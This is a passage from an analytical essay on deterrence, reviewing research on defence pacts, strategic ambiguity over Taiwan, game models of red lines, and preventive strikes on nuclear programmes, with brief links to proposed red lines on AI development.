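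Ukraine differed because the clearest American statement was about what the United States would not do. In December 2021, as Russian troops gathered near the border, President Joe Biden ruled out sending American forces to fight for Ukraine. He threatened severe economic sanctions instead and repeated that the United States would defend its NATO allies. After Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, Biden imposed sanctions and kept American forces out of the fighting, as he had said he would.

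This resembles the earlier example of a defender that cares about only one of two islands and truthfully says which. By being candid, Biden reduced the danger of a war between Russia and NATO, but he also told President Vladimir Putin that Russia would not have to fight American troops in Ukraine. It is impossible to know whether Putin would have held back if Biden had said nothing. Russian leaders seem to have expected to take Kyiv within days, so they may have thought, as Kim did in 1950, that the war would be over before outside help mattered.

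Putin still had some reason to doubt what Biden said, because the United States had twice disclaimed any duty to defend a country and then fought for it, in 1950 and 1990.

### Do defence pacts prevent attacks?

Five crises are too few to show how often declarations work. Political scientists have turned to defence pacts, in which states promise to fight for one another, because there have been hundreds of them over two centuries.

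In 2003 Brett Ashley Leeds published a study of pairs of states between 1816 and 1944. For each pair in each year, she recorded whether one state had started a militarised dispute by threatening, displaying or using force against the other. She also recorded what each state's allies had promised to do, which earlier researchers had often ignored. After allowing for other influences, such as relative power, she found that a dispute was about 25% less likely when the potential victim had an ally pledged to defend it. A dispute was about 50% more likely when the potential attacker had either an ally pledged to join its attack or another state's promise to stay neutral.

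A promise of neutrality, like Biden's declaration, is about what a state will not do, although Leeds studied formal treaties with the attacker. Her result suggests that attackers take such promises into account.

In a 2011 study, Jesse Johnson and Leeds extended the analysis to 2001 and again found that states with defence pacts were attacked less often. They also found no sign that these states started more disputes, which somewhat eases the fear that a pledge will embolden an ally.

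If these studies are right, the benefit is modest. Suppose a state faces a 1% chance each year that a particular rival will start a dispute with it. Over forty years, it has a 33% chance of at least one such dispute. A pact that cuts the yearly risk by a quarter lowers the forty-year risk to 26%. Most disputes stop well short of war, so a study of disputes gives only indirect evidence of how many wars the pacts prevented.

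Michael Kenwick, John Vasquez and Matthew Powers disputed the whole finding in 2015. They compared the same states before and after they formed defensive alliances, rather than comparing states with alliances to states without them. Before 1945, disputes and wars tended to increase after a state formed an alliance, but this pattern faded in the nuclear age. They concluded that alliances had often provoked the rivals they were meant to deter. Germany's reaction to its encirclement before 1914 may be an example.

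Leeds and Johnson replied in 2017 that governments seek allies when they expect trouble, so trouble would often follow an alliance even if the alliance helped. Suppose a country normally faces a 2% risk of attack each year. A hostile neighbour rearms, raising the risk to 10%, and the country then signs a pact that halves it to 5%. Anyone comparing the years before the neighbour rearmed with the years after the pact will see the risk rise from 2% to 5% and may blame the pact, even though the risk would have been 10% without it.

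Comparing different countries can mislead in the same way. In a hypothetical world, 100 countries are in danger, each with a 10% yearly risk of attack, and 900 are safer, each with a 1% risk. Eighty of the countries in danger sign pacts that halve their risk.

| Group | Countries | Expected attacks in a year | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a pact | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| Without a pact | 920 | 11 | 1.2% |

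Countries with pacts are attacked about four times as often as countries without them, even though every pact works. Researchers try to correct for this by comparing countries that face similar dangers, but they can measure danger only roughly. For example, a government may have secret reports, which no dataset will include, that its neighbour is preparing for war.

There is also a bias in the opposite direction. States prefer to make promises to countries they would defend anyway, so the statistics may overstate the treaty's effect. Since nobody knows how large either bias is, the figure of a quarter is best treated as a rough estimate. The evidence that pacts deter still seems somewhat stronger than the evidence that they provoke, because the objection to the before-and-after comparison is so serious.

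Brett Benson argued in *Constructing International Security* (2012) that different kinds of alliance pledge should be analysed separately. Some promise help only if the ally is attacked, some promise it whatever the ally does, and some let the guarantor decide. In his analysis, pledges limited to defence tended to reduce conflict, while unconditional pledges that also supported an ally's own demands were associated with more conflict. Germany's blank cheque to Austria was an unconditional pledge of this kind. So whether a declaration emboldens an ally probably depends on whether the ally would lose the promised help by starting the fight.

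### The wars that did not happen

When deterrence succeeds, usually nothing happens. Historians can study the invasion of Kuwait in detail, but a government that considers an invasion and drops the idea may leave no record of why, or may never have been serious. The famous cases are therefore mostly failures, and anyone who judges declarations by them will underestimate how well declarations work.

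The same problem affects estimates of how often states keep their promises to allies. Leeds and two colleagues reported in 2000 that allies had honoured about three quarters of their promises in wars that began between 1816 and 1944. In 2018, Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann studied a longer period and found that states had kept only about half of their promises overall, and 22% after 1945.

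That last figure leaves out pledges that deterred an attack, so it doesn't show that most modern pledges are worthless. Suppose 80 of 100 pacts are firm and 20 are hollow, and that attackers can often tell which is which. They attack only one of the 80 countries with firm pacts but four of the 20 with hollow ones. Allies then honour one of the five promises tested, or 20%, although 80% of the pacts were firm.

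### Does a broken promise weaken the next one?

After Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in early 2014, critics said that Obama's failure to strike Syria had encouraged Putin. The charge relies on an old argument for fighting over places of little value, that adversaries elsewhere are watching. If that argument is right, a state that declares a red line also risks the credibility of all its other declarations.

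Daryl Press tested the idea in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) by reading what German leaders said privately about Britain and France before the Second World War, and what British and American leaders said privately about the Soviet Union during the crises over Berlin and Cuba. From 1958 Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines for the Western powers to give up their position in Berlin, then let the deadlines pass. Western officials still took his threats more seriously as the Soviet nuclear arsenal grew, though they should have found them less believable if reputation mattered most. Press concluded that leaders judge a threat by the other side's present power and interests and pay little attention to whether it has kept its word before.

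Hitler's remark that he had seen his enemies at Munich counts against this view. Press gives more weight to the military calculations in the same German discussions, and the earlier evidence that Poland's position was hopeless partly supports him.

Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo objected in 2015 that Press had looked for the effects of a state's record at the wrong time. They argued that a government considers its rival's record when it decides whether to start a crisis. Once the crisis has begun, everybody already knows that record, so leaders discuss what is new, such as troop movements. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo therefore used statistics on which states faced challenges. They found that states that had backed down in earlier disputes were more likely to be challenged later.

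Their objection to Press is a good one, but their own result could have another explanation. A state might back down in one dispute and be challenged again because it is weaker than the data suggest, or because its rivals know it is divided at home, in which case its reputation would have little to do with the second challenge. The two studies are still compatible, since a state's past conduct may influence whether others challenge it, while its forces and interests matter more once they do.

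Danielle Lupton argued in *Reputation for Resolve* (2020), using experiments and archives, that adversaries judge the resolve of individual leaders, largely from how they speak and act early in their time in office. One of her examples is Khrushchev's low opinion of Kennedy after their first encounters. If she is right, a new president does not fully inherit either the damage from a predecessor's broken promise or the benefit of a kept one. A declaration meant to last for decades would then need support from something that remains after the leader who made it leaves office, such as a treaty or troops on the ground.

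The link between Syria and Crimea looks weak on this evidence. Putin cared far more about Ukraine than Obama did, the United States had never promised to fight for it, and Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008, before Obama drew any red line. It is more plausible that Assad learned from the lack of an American strike. His forces used sarin again in April 2017, in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Three days later Donald Trump, who was by then president, ordered the launch of 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base.

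## The case for leaving a response unclear

Strategic ambiguity is the policy of deliberately leaving open whether, when or how a state would respond to an attack. Governments still make vague commitments, often on purpose, although Benson notes in *Constructing International Security* that people have blamed such commitments for many wars, most famously the First World War, which Grey failed to prevent in 1914.

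A government can be vague about whether it will respond at all, as the United States is about a Chinese attack on Taiwan. It can be vague about the point at which it will respond, as Chamberlain was when he guaranteed Poland's independence without mentioning Danzig. It can also be vague about the means. In the 1990s American officials promised a devastating response to any use of chemical weapons but would not say whether it would be nuclear. These choices need separate defences. A government that wants to be free to stay out of a war has to be vague about whether it will fight, and one that wants to stop an adversary from advancing in small steps may prefer to be vague about the point at which it will respond. If any of these defences succeeds, premise 4 of the argument for declarations, that the drawbacks of being explicit are smaller than the danger it removes, is false in at least some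 cases.

### Room to stay out of the wrong war

In his book *Untied Hands*, Reiter argues that governments avoid binding themselves because they fear being drawn into the wrong war. He says leaders would rather make a less believable commitment than give up the chance to stay out.

Reiter's best evidence comes from alliance treaties. He finds that every one since 1945 is worded flexibly enough for a member to stay out of a war without violating it. Even NATO's founding treaty requires each member to take only "such action as it deems necessary" when another is attacked. Reiter therefore finds no clear violation of an alliance treaty since 1945, whereas Berkemeier and Fuhrmann found that states had kept only 22% of their alliance promises in that period. The difference presumably lies in what counts as a promise, since a state that stays out of a war may let its ally down badly without violating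 the text of the treaty.

According to Reiter, on the rare occasions when a government wants a firmer commitment, it adds a spoken statement to the treaty and usually binds itself no more than it thinks it must. He accepts that leaders sometimes bind themselves more tightly. President Lyndon Johnson believed in 1964 that an alliance obliged him to defend South Vietnam, but Reiter considers him an exception because other presidents used loopholes in the same treaty to stay out of several conflicts.

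A variation on the island game shows why a government might want a loophole. Suppose a defender would lose 10 by giving up the island. Nine times out of ten, fighting for it would mean a loss of 5, but the tenth time the war would turn nuclear and the loss would be 100. The defender will know which case it faces when the challenge comes. If it has bound itself, it must fight in both cases, and its average loss from a challenge is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 14.5. If it has kept a loophole, it gives up the island in the nuclear case, and its average loss is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 5.5. With a 10% chance of a challenge, the flexible pledge therefore has an expected loss of 0.55. A binding pledge would be better only if it cut the chance of a challenge below about 3.8%. That reduction would be hard to achieve, because a challenger that expects a fight nine times out of ten already has good reason to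 stay away.

Reiter's evidence is mainly about what states do, and it is only indirect evidence that they are right to do it. Leaders who have thought hard about a war they might have to fight probably know something about their own interests. But they may also keep their options open because it spares them a difficult decision, and some of the consequences fall on the ally, which has no say. Reiter observes in *Untied Hands* (2025), a short summary of the book, that India and Pakistan stopped well short of a full war in their recent border clashes, NATO stayed out of the fighting in Ukraine, and Iran, Israel and the United States all limited their attacks on one another. These cases suggest that governments that keep their options open can stop a conflict from spreading. They are much weaker evidence that keeping options open prevents conflicts from starting, since Russia invaded a country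 that nobody had promised to fight for.

Joffe, in *A Single British Soldier*, agrees that the NATO treaty contains no automatic obligation, but draws the opposite lesson. He argues that 300,000 American troops with nuclear weapons kept the peace in Cold War Europe, because the Soviet Union could not attack the allies without attacking the United States. Reiter disputes a slightly different claim, that presidents sent small contingents to Europe as tripwires. A force of 300,000 was large enough to do a good deal of fighting. The two accounts are compatible if the United States kept its stated commitments flexible and used its troops to reassure its allies.

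### Vague threats that bind anyway

Sagan (2000), in *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats*, doubts the flexibility argument's assumption that a leader who has been vague will feel free to choose a response when a crisis comes. He was writing about calculated ambiguity, the American policy on chemical and biological weapons. The United States had given up such weapons and could not retaliate in kind, so officials hinted at a nuclear response without promising one.

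Sagan argues that a hint of nuclear retaliation can deter an adversary only by giving the president a reputation to protect. The adversary can judge for itself most of what else matters, including which American interests are at stake and whether it could hit back. A hint should not change those judgments, because a bluffing president would drop the same hint. The pressure to protect the president's reputation makes retaliation more likely, which makes the hint both a deterrent and a danger that Sagan calls the commitment trap.

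Suppose that without any hint of nuclear retaliation, there is a 10% chance of a chemical attack and a 2% chance that the president would respond to one with nuclear weapons. The risk of nuclear use is then 0.2%. If a hint halves the chance of an attack but raises the chance of a nuclear response to 30%, the risk of nuclear use rises to 1.5%. A hint that works well as a deterrent can therefore still make nuclear use more than seven times as likely.

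Sagan's main example is the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy's warnings of September 1962 did not specify a response, but in October he thought they obliged him to act. His staff drafted a speech announcing an air attack on Cuba and justifying it partly as a way to show that the United States "means what it says". The example only partly supports Sagan, though. Kennedy had been fairly clear about what would trigger a response but vague about what he would do, and he felt he had to respond, though not necessarily by bombing. Choosing a blockade, as he did, would have been much harder if he had promised an air strike in September.

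The Gulf War of 1991 also doesn't clearly support either side. President George H. W. Bush and his advisers had decided privately in December 1990 not to use nuclear weapons even if Iraq used chemical ones. On 9 January Bush wrote to Saddam Hussein that the American people would demand "the strongest possible response" to three things: chemical or biological attacks, terrorism, and the destruction of Kuwait's oil installations. Iraq used no chemical or biological weapons, and its head of military intelligence later said that this was because it feared American nuclear weapons. Sagan is sceptical, because Saddam could win sympathy abroad by posing as the victim of nuclear threats. Doing so was also less embarrassing than admitting that he had feared losing power, which Secretary of State James Baker had threatened much more plainly. Iraq did the other two things on Bush's list, and Bush did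 not use nuclear weapons or overthrow Saddam in response. This suggests that a vague threat need not commit the leader who makes it to carrying it out.

Ambiguity is also hard for a large government to keep up. During the Gulf War a Marine general told a reporter that the answer to a chemical attack would be "something terrible", and later admitted he had made this up. In 1996 a Pentagon official named the nuclear bomb he would use on a suspected chemical plant in Libya, and the outcry forced the Pentagon to rule out a nuclear attack on it. Two years later the general in charge of American nuclear forces told reporters that the United States would use nuclear weapons against rogue states that used weapons of mass destruction. Bush and Baker revealed in their memoirs that they had been bluffing, so a president who wants to frighten an adversary in the same way must now be more explicit.

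A state that fears a sudden nuclear strike may also let its officers retaliate without orders. Saddam said in 1990 that he had told his commanders to fire chemical weapons at Israel if an atomic bomb hit an Iraqi city and they heard nothing from their superiors. On 28 January 1991, American aircraft blew up an ammunition bunker near Basra. The explosion was so large that the Soviet and Israeli governments both asked Washington whether it had been nuclear, and an Iraqi officer might have wondered too.

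The French strategist Bruno Tertrais, in a reply quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, asked why there should be a trap if nobody has promised a nuclear response. He could not believe that a president would make such a terrible decision for the sake of reputation. In *Responding to Chemical and Biological Threats*, an exchange with his critics, Sagan maintained that nuclear threats can deter whether officials state them vaguely or clearly. Both seem partly right. Bush's conduct suggests that a vague threat binds a leader less than a clear one, but Kennedy's suggests that it may still bind him somewhat.

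Sagan wants the United States to promise a swift and devastating conventional response, which it would be willing to carry out, rather than be vaguer about what it would do. In the terms used earlier, he would replace a threat with a warning. His argument therefore supports declaring what a state would do anyway and counts against threatening anything else, whether vaguely or explicitly. In a later essay, he proposes deterrence by denial against biological attacks and cyberattacks instead of hints about nuclear weapons.

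A state can lose its freedom to choose a response even if it has said very little in advance. Modern War Institute's *The Corcyra Dilemma* points out that an attack can change how much a commitment matters to the state that made it. This happened to Truman in June 1950, when South Korea suddenly became far more important to him than it had been in his own policy papers.

### Deterring one side without encouraging the other

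Some defenders have to influence two governments at once. A firm promise to a small ally may stop the ally's rival from attacking but also make the ally less willing to compromise, while a weak promise may have the opposite effects. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing called this the deterrence-versus-restraint dilemma in 1977. *The Deterrence-Versus-Restraint Dilemma in Extended Deterrence* (Zagare and Kilgour, 2006) analyses it as a three-player game.

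The challenger begins by making a demand of the ally or leaving it alone. The ally can give in or hold firm. If it holds firm, the defender decides whether to support it. If the defender supports the ally, the challenger must fight or back down. If not, the ally has to give in and may then break with the defender. Zagare and Kilgour illustrate the game with these payoffs.

| Outcome | Challenger | Ally | Defender |
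|---|---|---|---|
| No demand | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Ally gives in at once | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Challenger backs down | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| War | 1 if determined, −1 if hesitant | 4 | 1 |
| Defender abandons ally, which stays loyal | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Defender abandons ally, which breaks away | 8 | 1 if disloyal, −1 if loyal | 0 |

The defender does not care enough about the dispute itself to fight over it, since abandoning an ally that stays loyal (2) is better than war (1). But it would fight to avoid losing the ally for good (0). If the defender expects the challenger to fight and thinks an abandoned ally would leave with probability q, abandoning the ally is worth 2(1 − q), which is less than 1 only if q is above 50%. A promise of full support is therefore believable when the ally would probably leave without it, and in that case nobody challenges.

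When the ally is more likely to stay, the defender's best policy is what Zagare and Kilgour call a straddle strategy, which means supporting the ally some of the time without revealing in advance whether it will. A loyal ally gets a payoff of 4 from a war fought with the defender's help, 0 if the defender abandons it and 2 if it gives in at once, so a 50% chance of support leaves it indifferent between holding firm and giving in. This uncertainty restrains the ally somewhat. It also sometimes deters a hesitant challenger, but never one that would rather fight than back down. Zagare and Kilgour think that Grey's vagueness in 1914 was the best policy available to such a divided government, and that it failed because Germany was determined.

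Their result depends on the defender having only a limited interest in the ally. If it would rather fight than abandon even a loyal ally, they note, it would always support the ally and the challenger would always hold back. The ally in the game also cannot start a dispute, only resist or accept a demand, so the game is a better guide to stubborn allies than to reckless ones.

*Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment* presents a model that is more favourable to ambiguity. It uses Daniel Ellsberg's finding that people tend to avoid bets whose odds they do not know. Suppose China and Taiwan both think the chance that America would help Taiwan is between 20% and 80%, but cannot narrow it down. If both plan for the worst, China will act as if the chance were 80% and not attack, while Taiwan will act as if it were 20% and spend more on its own defence. A clear promise would encourage Taiwan to spend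 less, and a clear refusal would encourage China to attack, so in this model ambiguity deters better than either.

However, the argument reverses if both governments are hopeful. China would then plan for 20% and Taiwan for 80%, which is the worst combination. Governments have often been hopeful like this. Bethmann seems to have hoped for British neutrality until the evening of 29 July 1914, and Stalin approved Kim's invasion believing that the Americans would probably stay out.

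### American policy on Taiwan

The United States ended its formal alliance with Taiwan after recognising the government in Beijing in 1979. The Taiwan Relations Act of that year describes any attempt to settle the island's future by force as a matter of grave concern, but does not oblige the United States to fight. Since then, as Turpin explains in *The case for greater clarity and less ambiguity in the Taiwan Strait* (2026), US policy has been not to say publicly whether American forces would intervene. RAND's *'Strategic Ambiguity' May Have U.S. and Taiwan Trapped in a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) calls the intended effect dual deterrence. China is meant to hold back because American forces might intervene, and Taiwan is meant to avoid provoking China, for example by declaring independence, because they might not.

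In 2020 Richard Haass and David Sacks of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organisation, proposed "strategic clarity" instead. They wanted the United States to state explicitly that it would respond to any Chinese use of force against Taiwan. The American Conservative's *‘Strategic Clarity’ on Taiwan Is Clearly Mad* quotes their main reason, that ambiguity was unlikely to deter a China that was becoming more assertive and militarily stronger. The magazine replies that the United States has no compelling reason to take on another major commitment.

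China's growing strength is a weaker argument for clarity than Haass and Sacks suggest, because promising to defend Taiwan adds no submarines or missiles. China's assertiveness is a better argument, because Beijing may have begun to hope that the United States would stay out.

A second argument for clarity, made in Just Security's *Strategic Ambiguity Isn't Working to Deter China on Taiwan*, is that American vagueness encourages each potential defender to wait for somebody else to take on the burden, as bystanders do at an accident. The article recommends a pact modelled on the NATO treaty. Reiter's reading of that treaty suggests that such a pact would leave each member more room to stay out than the article implies, but joint planning would still make it easier for them to act together.

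Restraining Taiwan may not require ambiguity. The Strategist's *The false dichotomy between strategic clarity and dual deterrence on Taiwan* criticises both camps for assuming that it does. The United States could promise to defend Taiwan against an unprovoked attack and say just as plainly that the promise would lapse if Taiwan declared independence. Benson's finding that purely defensive pledges tended to reduce conflict gives this idea some support. But Beijing and Washington might disagree about what counts as provocation, which would make it unclear when the promise applied.

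Anyone who drafts a promise to use force has to settle many details. The Belfer Center's *Debating U.S. Commitments to Taiwan* concludes that the United States would have to say whether its promise covered a blockade or harassment short of war, and what it would do in each case. The paper also recommends asking Taiwan for defence reforms in return. The Quincy Institute's *Beyond Strategic Ambiguity* proposes the opposite kind of clarity, in which the United States would rule out fighting for Taiwan directly and support it by other means, much as Biden did with Ukraine in 2021.

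American statements about Taiwan have often contradicted each other. President Biden said four times in 2021 and 2022 that the United States would defend Taiwan, and each time officials said that the policy had not changed. In May 2026 Donald Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Beijing, and then appeared to depart from the Six Assurances, promises the United States made to Taiwan in 1982 (Sim, *Trump backs ‘Six Assurances’ to Taiwan but no arms sale timeline*, 2026). In June the diplomat Michael DeSombre said that the assurances still stood, but he gave no date for further arms sales. After Xi visited the White House in September, the American ambassador to China said that the policy was unchanged (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged after Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). The two leaders had not discussed Taiwan in detail, and China kept up its military drills and political pressure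 (Chew, *Trump and Xi didn’t ‘talk much’ about Taiwan*, 2026).

If the United States steadily refuses to say whether it would defend Taiwan, Chinese leaders have to plan for American intervention as a serious possibility, but if it gives conflicting answers, they can believe whichever one suits them. Brookings' *Repairing America's signaling on Taiwan* calls for a consistent posture, which both supporters and opponents of ambiguity could accept.

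A government that says when it might use force can face retaliation even in peacetime, as Japan did in 2025. On 7 November the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan involving warships could become a "survival-threatening situation" for Japan. Laws passed in 2015 require such a situation before Japan may use force to help a partner under attack. Earlier prime ministers had avoided publicly applying the term to Taiwan while in office. China demanded a retraction, advised its citizens not to travel to Japan and halted imports of Japanese seafood. Takaichi refused to withdraw the remark, but said that it did not change Japanese policy and that she would avoid discussing specific cases in future.

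Takaichi was predicting how Japan might apply its own law, which is far short of promising to fight. China still retaliated within days, whereas any effect on Chinese military planning is invisible and may not exist. Critics of premise 4 have this kind of case in mind. However, the dispute may have made her remark more informative, because she stood by it after China retaliated.

### Advancing up to the line

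An adversary can also learn from a declared line how far it can safely go. Suppose a challenger can advance any distance from 0 to 10 in one move and gains 1 for each unit. Crossing the defender's line starts a war, in which the challenger suffers a penalty. If everyone knows the line is at 6, the challenger stops there, because going on to 10 would gain it only 4 more, which is not worth a penalty of 12, or even one of 6.

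Now suppose the defender keeps the line secret, and the challenger thinks it is equally likely to lie anywhere from 2 to 10, so the average is still 6. Each unit beyond 2 gains the challenger 1 but adds one eighth to the chance of war. If the penalty is 12, the expected loss per unit is 12/8 = 1.5, which is more than the gain, so the challenger stops at 2. If the penalty is 6, the expected loss per unit is only 6/8 = 0.75, so the challenger goes all the way to 10. It has then certainly crossed the line, but it gets 10 − 6 = 4 instead of the 2 it would have had by stopping at 2.

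| | Penalty of 12 | Penalty of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Known line at 6 | Stops at 6, no war | Stops at 6, no war |
| Secret line between 2 and 10 | Stops at 2, no war | Goes to 10, war |

Ambiguity therefore restrains the challenger more than a known line does when the penalty is heavy, but it can cause a war when the penalty is lighter. A known line holds for any penalty above 4, while a secret one holds only for penalties above 8. Some defenders of vague red lines around AI development rely on the result for heavy penalties.

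Deterrence depends on the penalty the challenger expects. If the penalty for war is 12 but the challenger thinks there is only a 50% chance that the defender will fight, the expected penalty is 6. That is still enough to deter it from crossing a known line, but not a secret one. A government that is vague about where its line is should therefore be especially clear that it will enforce it. American policy on Taiwan is vague about both where the line is and whether the United States would enforce it.

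The result also changes if the challenger can advance slowly, stop as soon as fighting begins, and keep what it has taken. With a secret line and a penalty of 6, the challenger now goes no further than 4, because the closer it gets to 10 without a response, the more likely the next step is to trigger one. The chance of war is then 2/8, or 25%. The defender loses less ground than it would with a known line at 6, but it accepts a risk of war that the known line would avoid.

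Chang-Liao and Fang (2022) defend American ambiguity partly on the ground that it helps the United States and its allies to counter grey-zone coercion, or pressure short of open war. This example gives their view only limited support. The likely penalty for one more patrol or military exercise is small, so keeping the line secret does little to restrain a challenger. China has also increased this kind of pressure on Taiwan during decades of American ambiguity. Schelling's preferred remedy, a small punishment at each stage, may work better. If the defender could impose a penalty of 1.2 for every unit beyond 2, the challenger would stop at 2 even though it knew exactly what to expect.

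### Keeping one's weapons secret

States can also be vague about their strength. Israel has never officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, and Saddam Hussein left the world uncertain about his chemical and biological arsenal both when he had one and when he did not. Baliga and Sjöström (2008) ask whether such secrecy makes war more likely in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*. Most people assume that it does, and that inspections promote peace.

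In their model, a small power first decides whether to pay for an advanced weapons programme, which may fail. It then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. Finally, a big power decides whether to attack. The big power may be a dove that never attacks an unarmed state, a hawk that always attacks, or an opportunist that wants to attack only if the small power is unarmed.

Suppose an opportunist gains 4 by attacking an unarmed state and loses 6 by attacking an armed one. It won't attack if it thinks the chance that its target is armed is above 40%. Imagine 100 small states that look alike. If inspectors report on all of them, opportunists can safely attack every unarmed one, so each state has a strong reason to arm. If all of them keep inspectors out, just over 40 armed states are enough to protect the rest. Baliga and Sjöström call this protection "deterrence by doubt".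 It can reduce the spread of weapons and leave both the great power and the small states better off.

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, an armed small power may not dare to reveal its weapons, even though doing so could deter opportunists. There is a small chance that a small power is "crazy", in the model's term, and might pass its weapons to terrorists. A big power that took the revelation as a sign of craziness would have more reason to attack. But secrecy leads some opportunists to attack an armed state they would have left alone had they known about its weapons. These mistakes hurt the small power, which can be worse off than under full disclosure even when the big power benefits from the secrecy.

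In one version of the model, the big power can speak first. Opportunists then talk tough and demand inspections, while hawks and doves both sound conciliatory. Hawks and doves already know what they will do, so they have little use for information, and they would rather not give the small power a reason to arm. A conciliatory message is therefore poor evidence of peaceful intentions. This result holds only if hawks are rare enough for the small power to risk staying unarmed.

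Secrecy becomes more dangerous when a state has two enemies with opposite fears. Hummel (2015), in *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, models a country with one adversary inclined to attack if the country is weak and another inclined to strike first if it is growing strong. He finds that under some conditions the country does best to keep both uncertain of its strength. Iraq may have been in this position before 2003, with Iran as the first adversary and the United States as the second. Saddam told his inner circle that he had no weapons of mass destruction, but refused to remove all doubt because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack. Iran did not attack, but the United States invaded, and its leaders cited the weapons they believed he had as their main reason.

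## Military strikes and threats of nuclear retaliation

Other governments have tried to remove a suspected danger by bombing a single site rather than invading, as the United States did in Iraq. This is closer to what Yudkowsky proposes, and he has cited Israel's 1981 raid on an Iraqi reactor as a precedent. He thinks a state should announce such a strike beforehand, but Israel did not, and its reasons for secrecy in a later raid are a serious objection to his advice.

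### Raids on nuclear programmes

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel had complained to France about the reactor but had not announced that it would attack. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, calls the raid a "bolt from the blue". Two days later Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Israel would not let any enemy develop weapons of mass destruction to use against it. The declaration came too late to affect Iraq's decision to build Osirak, though it might have discouraged later projects.

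Iraq, then at war with Iran, did not retaliate for Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor, but it changed how it sought a bomb. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who used Iraqi sources, argued in 2011 that the raid led Saddam Hussein to begin a secret weapons programme much larger than any he had before, and that Iraq was close to a bomb ten years later. Defenders of the raid reply that it closed off the plutonium route and gained time. Saddam did run out of time, because he invaded Kuwait before the new programme had succeeded.

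On 6 September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria, which North Korea had helped build and which was not yet running. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush refused, and wrote in his memoirs that attacking a sovereign country "with no warning or announced justification" would have caused severe blowback. He wanted to expose the reactor and demand that Syria give it up, backed by the threat of force.

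Olmert preferred secrecy. Israel said nothing before the raid and did not admit to it until 2018, partly because Israeli officials thought President Assad would find it easier not to retaliate if nobody humiliated him in public. Assad bulldozed the site, denied that it had been a reactor and did not retaliate. Nobody can know whether he would have backed down if Bush had made his demand. But a public ultimatum would have given him time to protect the reactor and made it more embarrassing to give way, so silence may well have helped prevent a war.

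Israel was much more open about Iran. At the United Nations in September 2012, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu drew a red line across a cartoon of a bomb. Iran was not to accumulate enough 20% enriched uranium for one weapon after further enrichment, an amount analysts put at roughly 240 kilograms. Iran kept its stock below that level, partly by turning some of it into reactor fuel, until an interim agreement halted production in late 2013. This is some of the best historical evidence that such declarations work, although Iran was also under pressure from sanctions. In 2021, however, Iran began enriching to 60%, and Israel did not bomb its enrichment plants for another four years.

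In March 2025 President Trump gave Iran about two months to accept a new nuclear deal and said there would be bombing if it refused. Israel attacked on 13 June, shortly after the deadline, and American bombers joined on 22 June. The next round of talks was due on 15 June, and the Iranians reportedly did not expect an attack before then. The attackers had given a general warning but kept the date secret, which preserved much of the surprise.

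*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three enrichment plants known to be working at the time. Since then, Iran has not let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, return to the bombed sites or said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (International Business Times, 2026) puts that stock at 441 kilograms.

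Iran reported a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, to the agency on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential report in which the agency admits that it still does not know exactly where the plant is. The attackers set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but they and everyone else now know less about what is left.

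Iran replied by firing about 500 ballistic missiles at Israel, killing around thirty people. It also fired 14 missiles at an American base in Qatar, but gave warning first and killed nobody. A ceasefire followed the next day. Iran showed far less restraint after the next attack, on 28 February 2026, when American and Israeli strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. By the end of March it had fired more than 500 missiles and nearly 2,000 drones across the region, according to an Iranian count reported by The Next Web (2026).

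Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which a state targeted nuclear sites or materials in a country without nuclear weapons, mostly during ongoing wars. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) assembled all the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. In the 2009 working paper, they report that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor fear of international condemnation seemed to deter attackers. States were more likely to attack when they thought the other country might use nuclear weapons or become more aggressive once it had them.

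This finding supports Yudkowsky's assumption that a sufficiently frightened government will accept severe consequences. But Osirak, al-Kibar and the Iranian plants all belonged to countries without nuclear weapons, so their attackers faced the threat of conventional rather than nuclear retaliation. The data may also leave out governments that were so thoroughly deterred that they never seriously considered an attack. Fuhrmann writes that the United States refrained from bombing Chinese and North Korean facilities partly because it expected the military consequences to be too severe.

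### Conventional attacks on nuclear-armed states

The United States discussed attacking China's nuclear programme just before China had a bomb. President Kennedy considered having Taiwanese saboteurs destroy China's nuclear plants, and his government looked at using tactical nuclear weapons. In July 1963 his envoy in Moscow asked Khrushchev about acting against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev was not interested. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. By then, a State Department study had concluded that a Chinese bomb would change the balance of power too little to justify the risks of an attack. China carried out its first test that October.

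Kennedy never publicly promised to stop the Chinese bomb, which made it easier for Johnson to drop the idea once the danger looked smaller. If Kennedy had declared a red line, Johnson would have had to choose between a war he no longer thought necessary and a public retreat.

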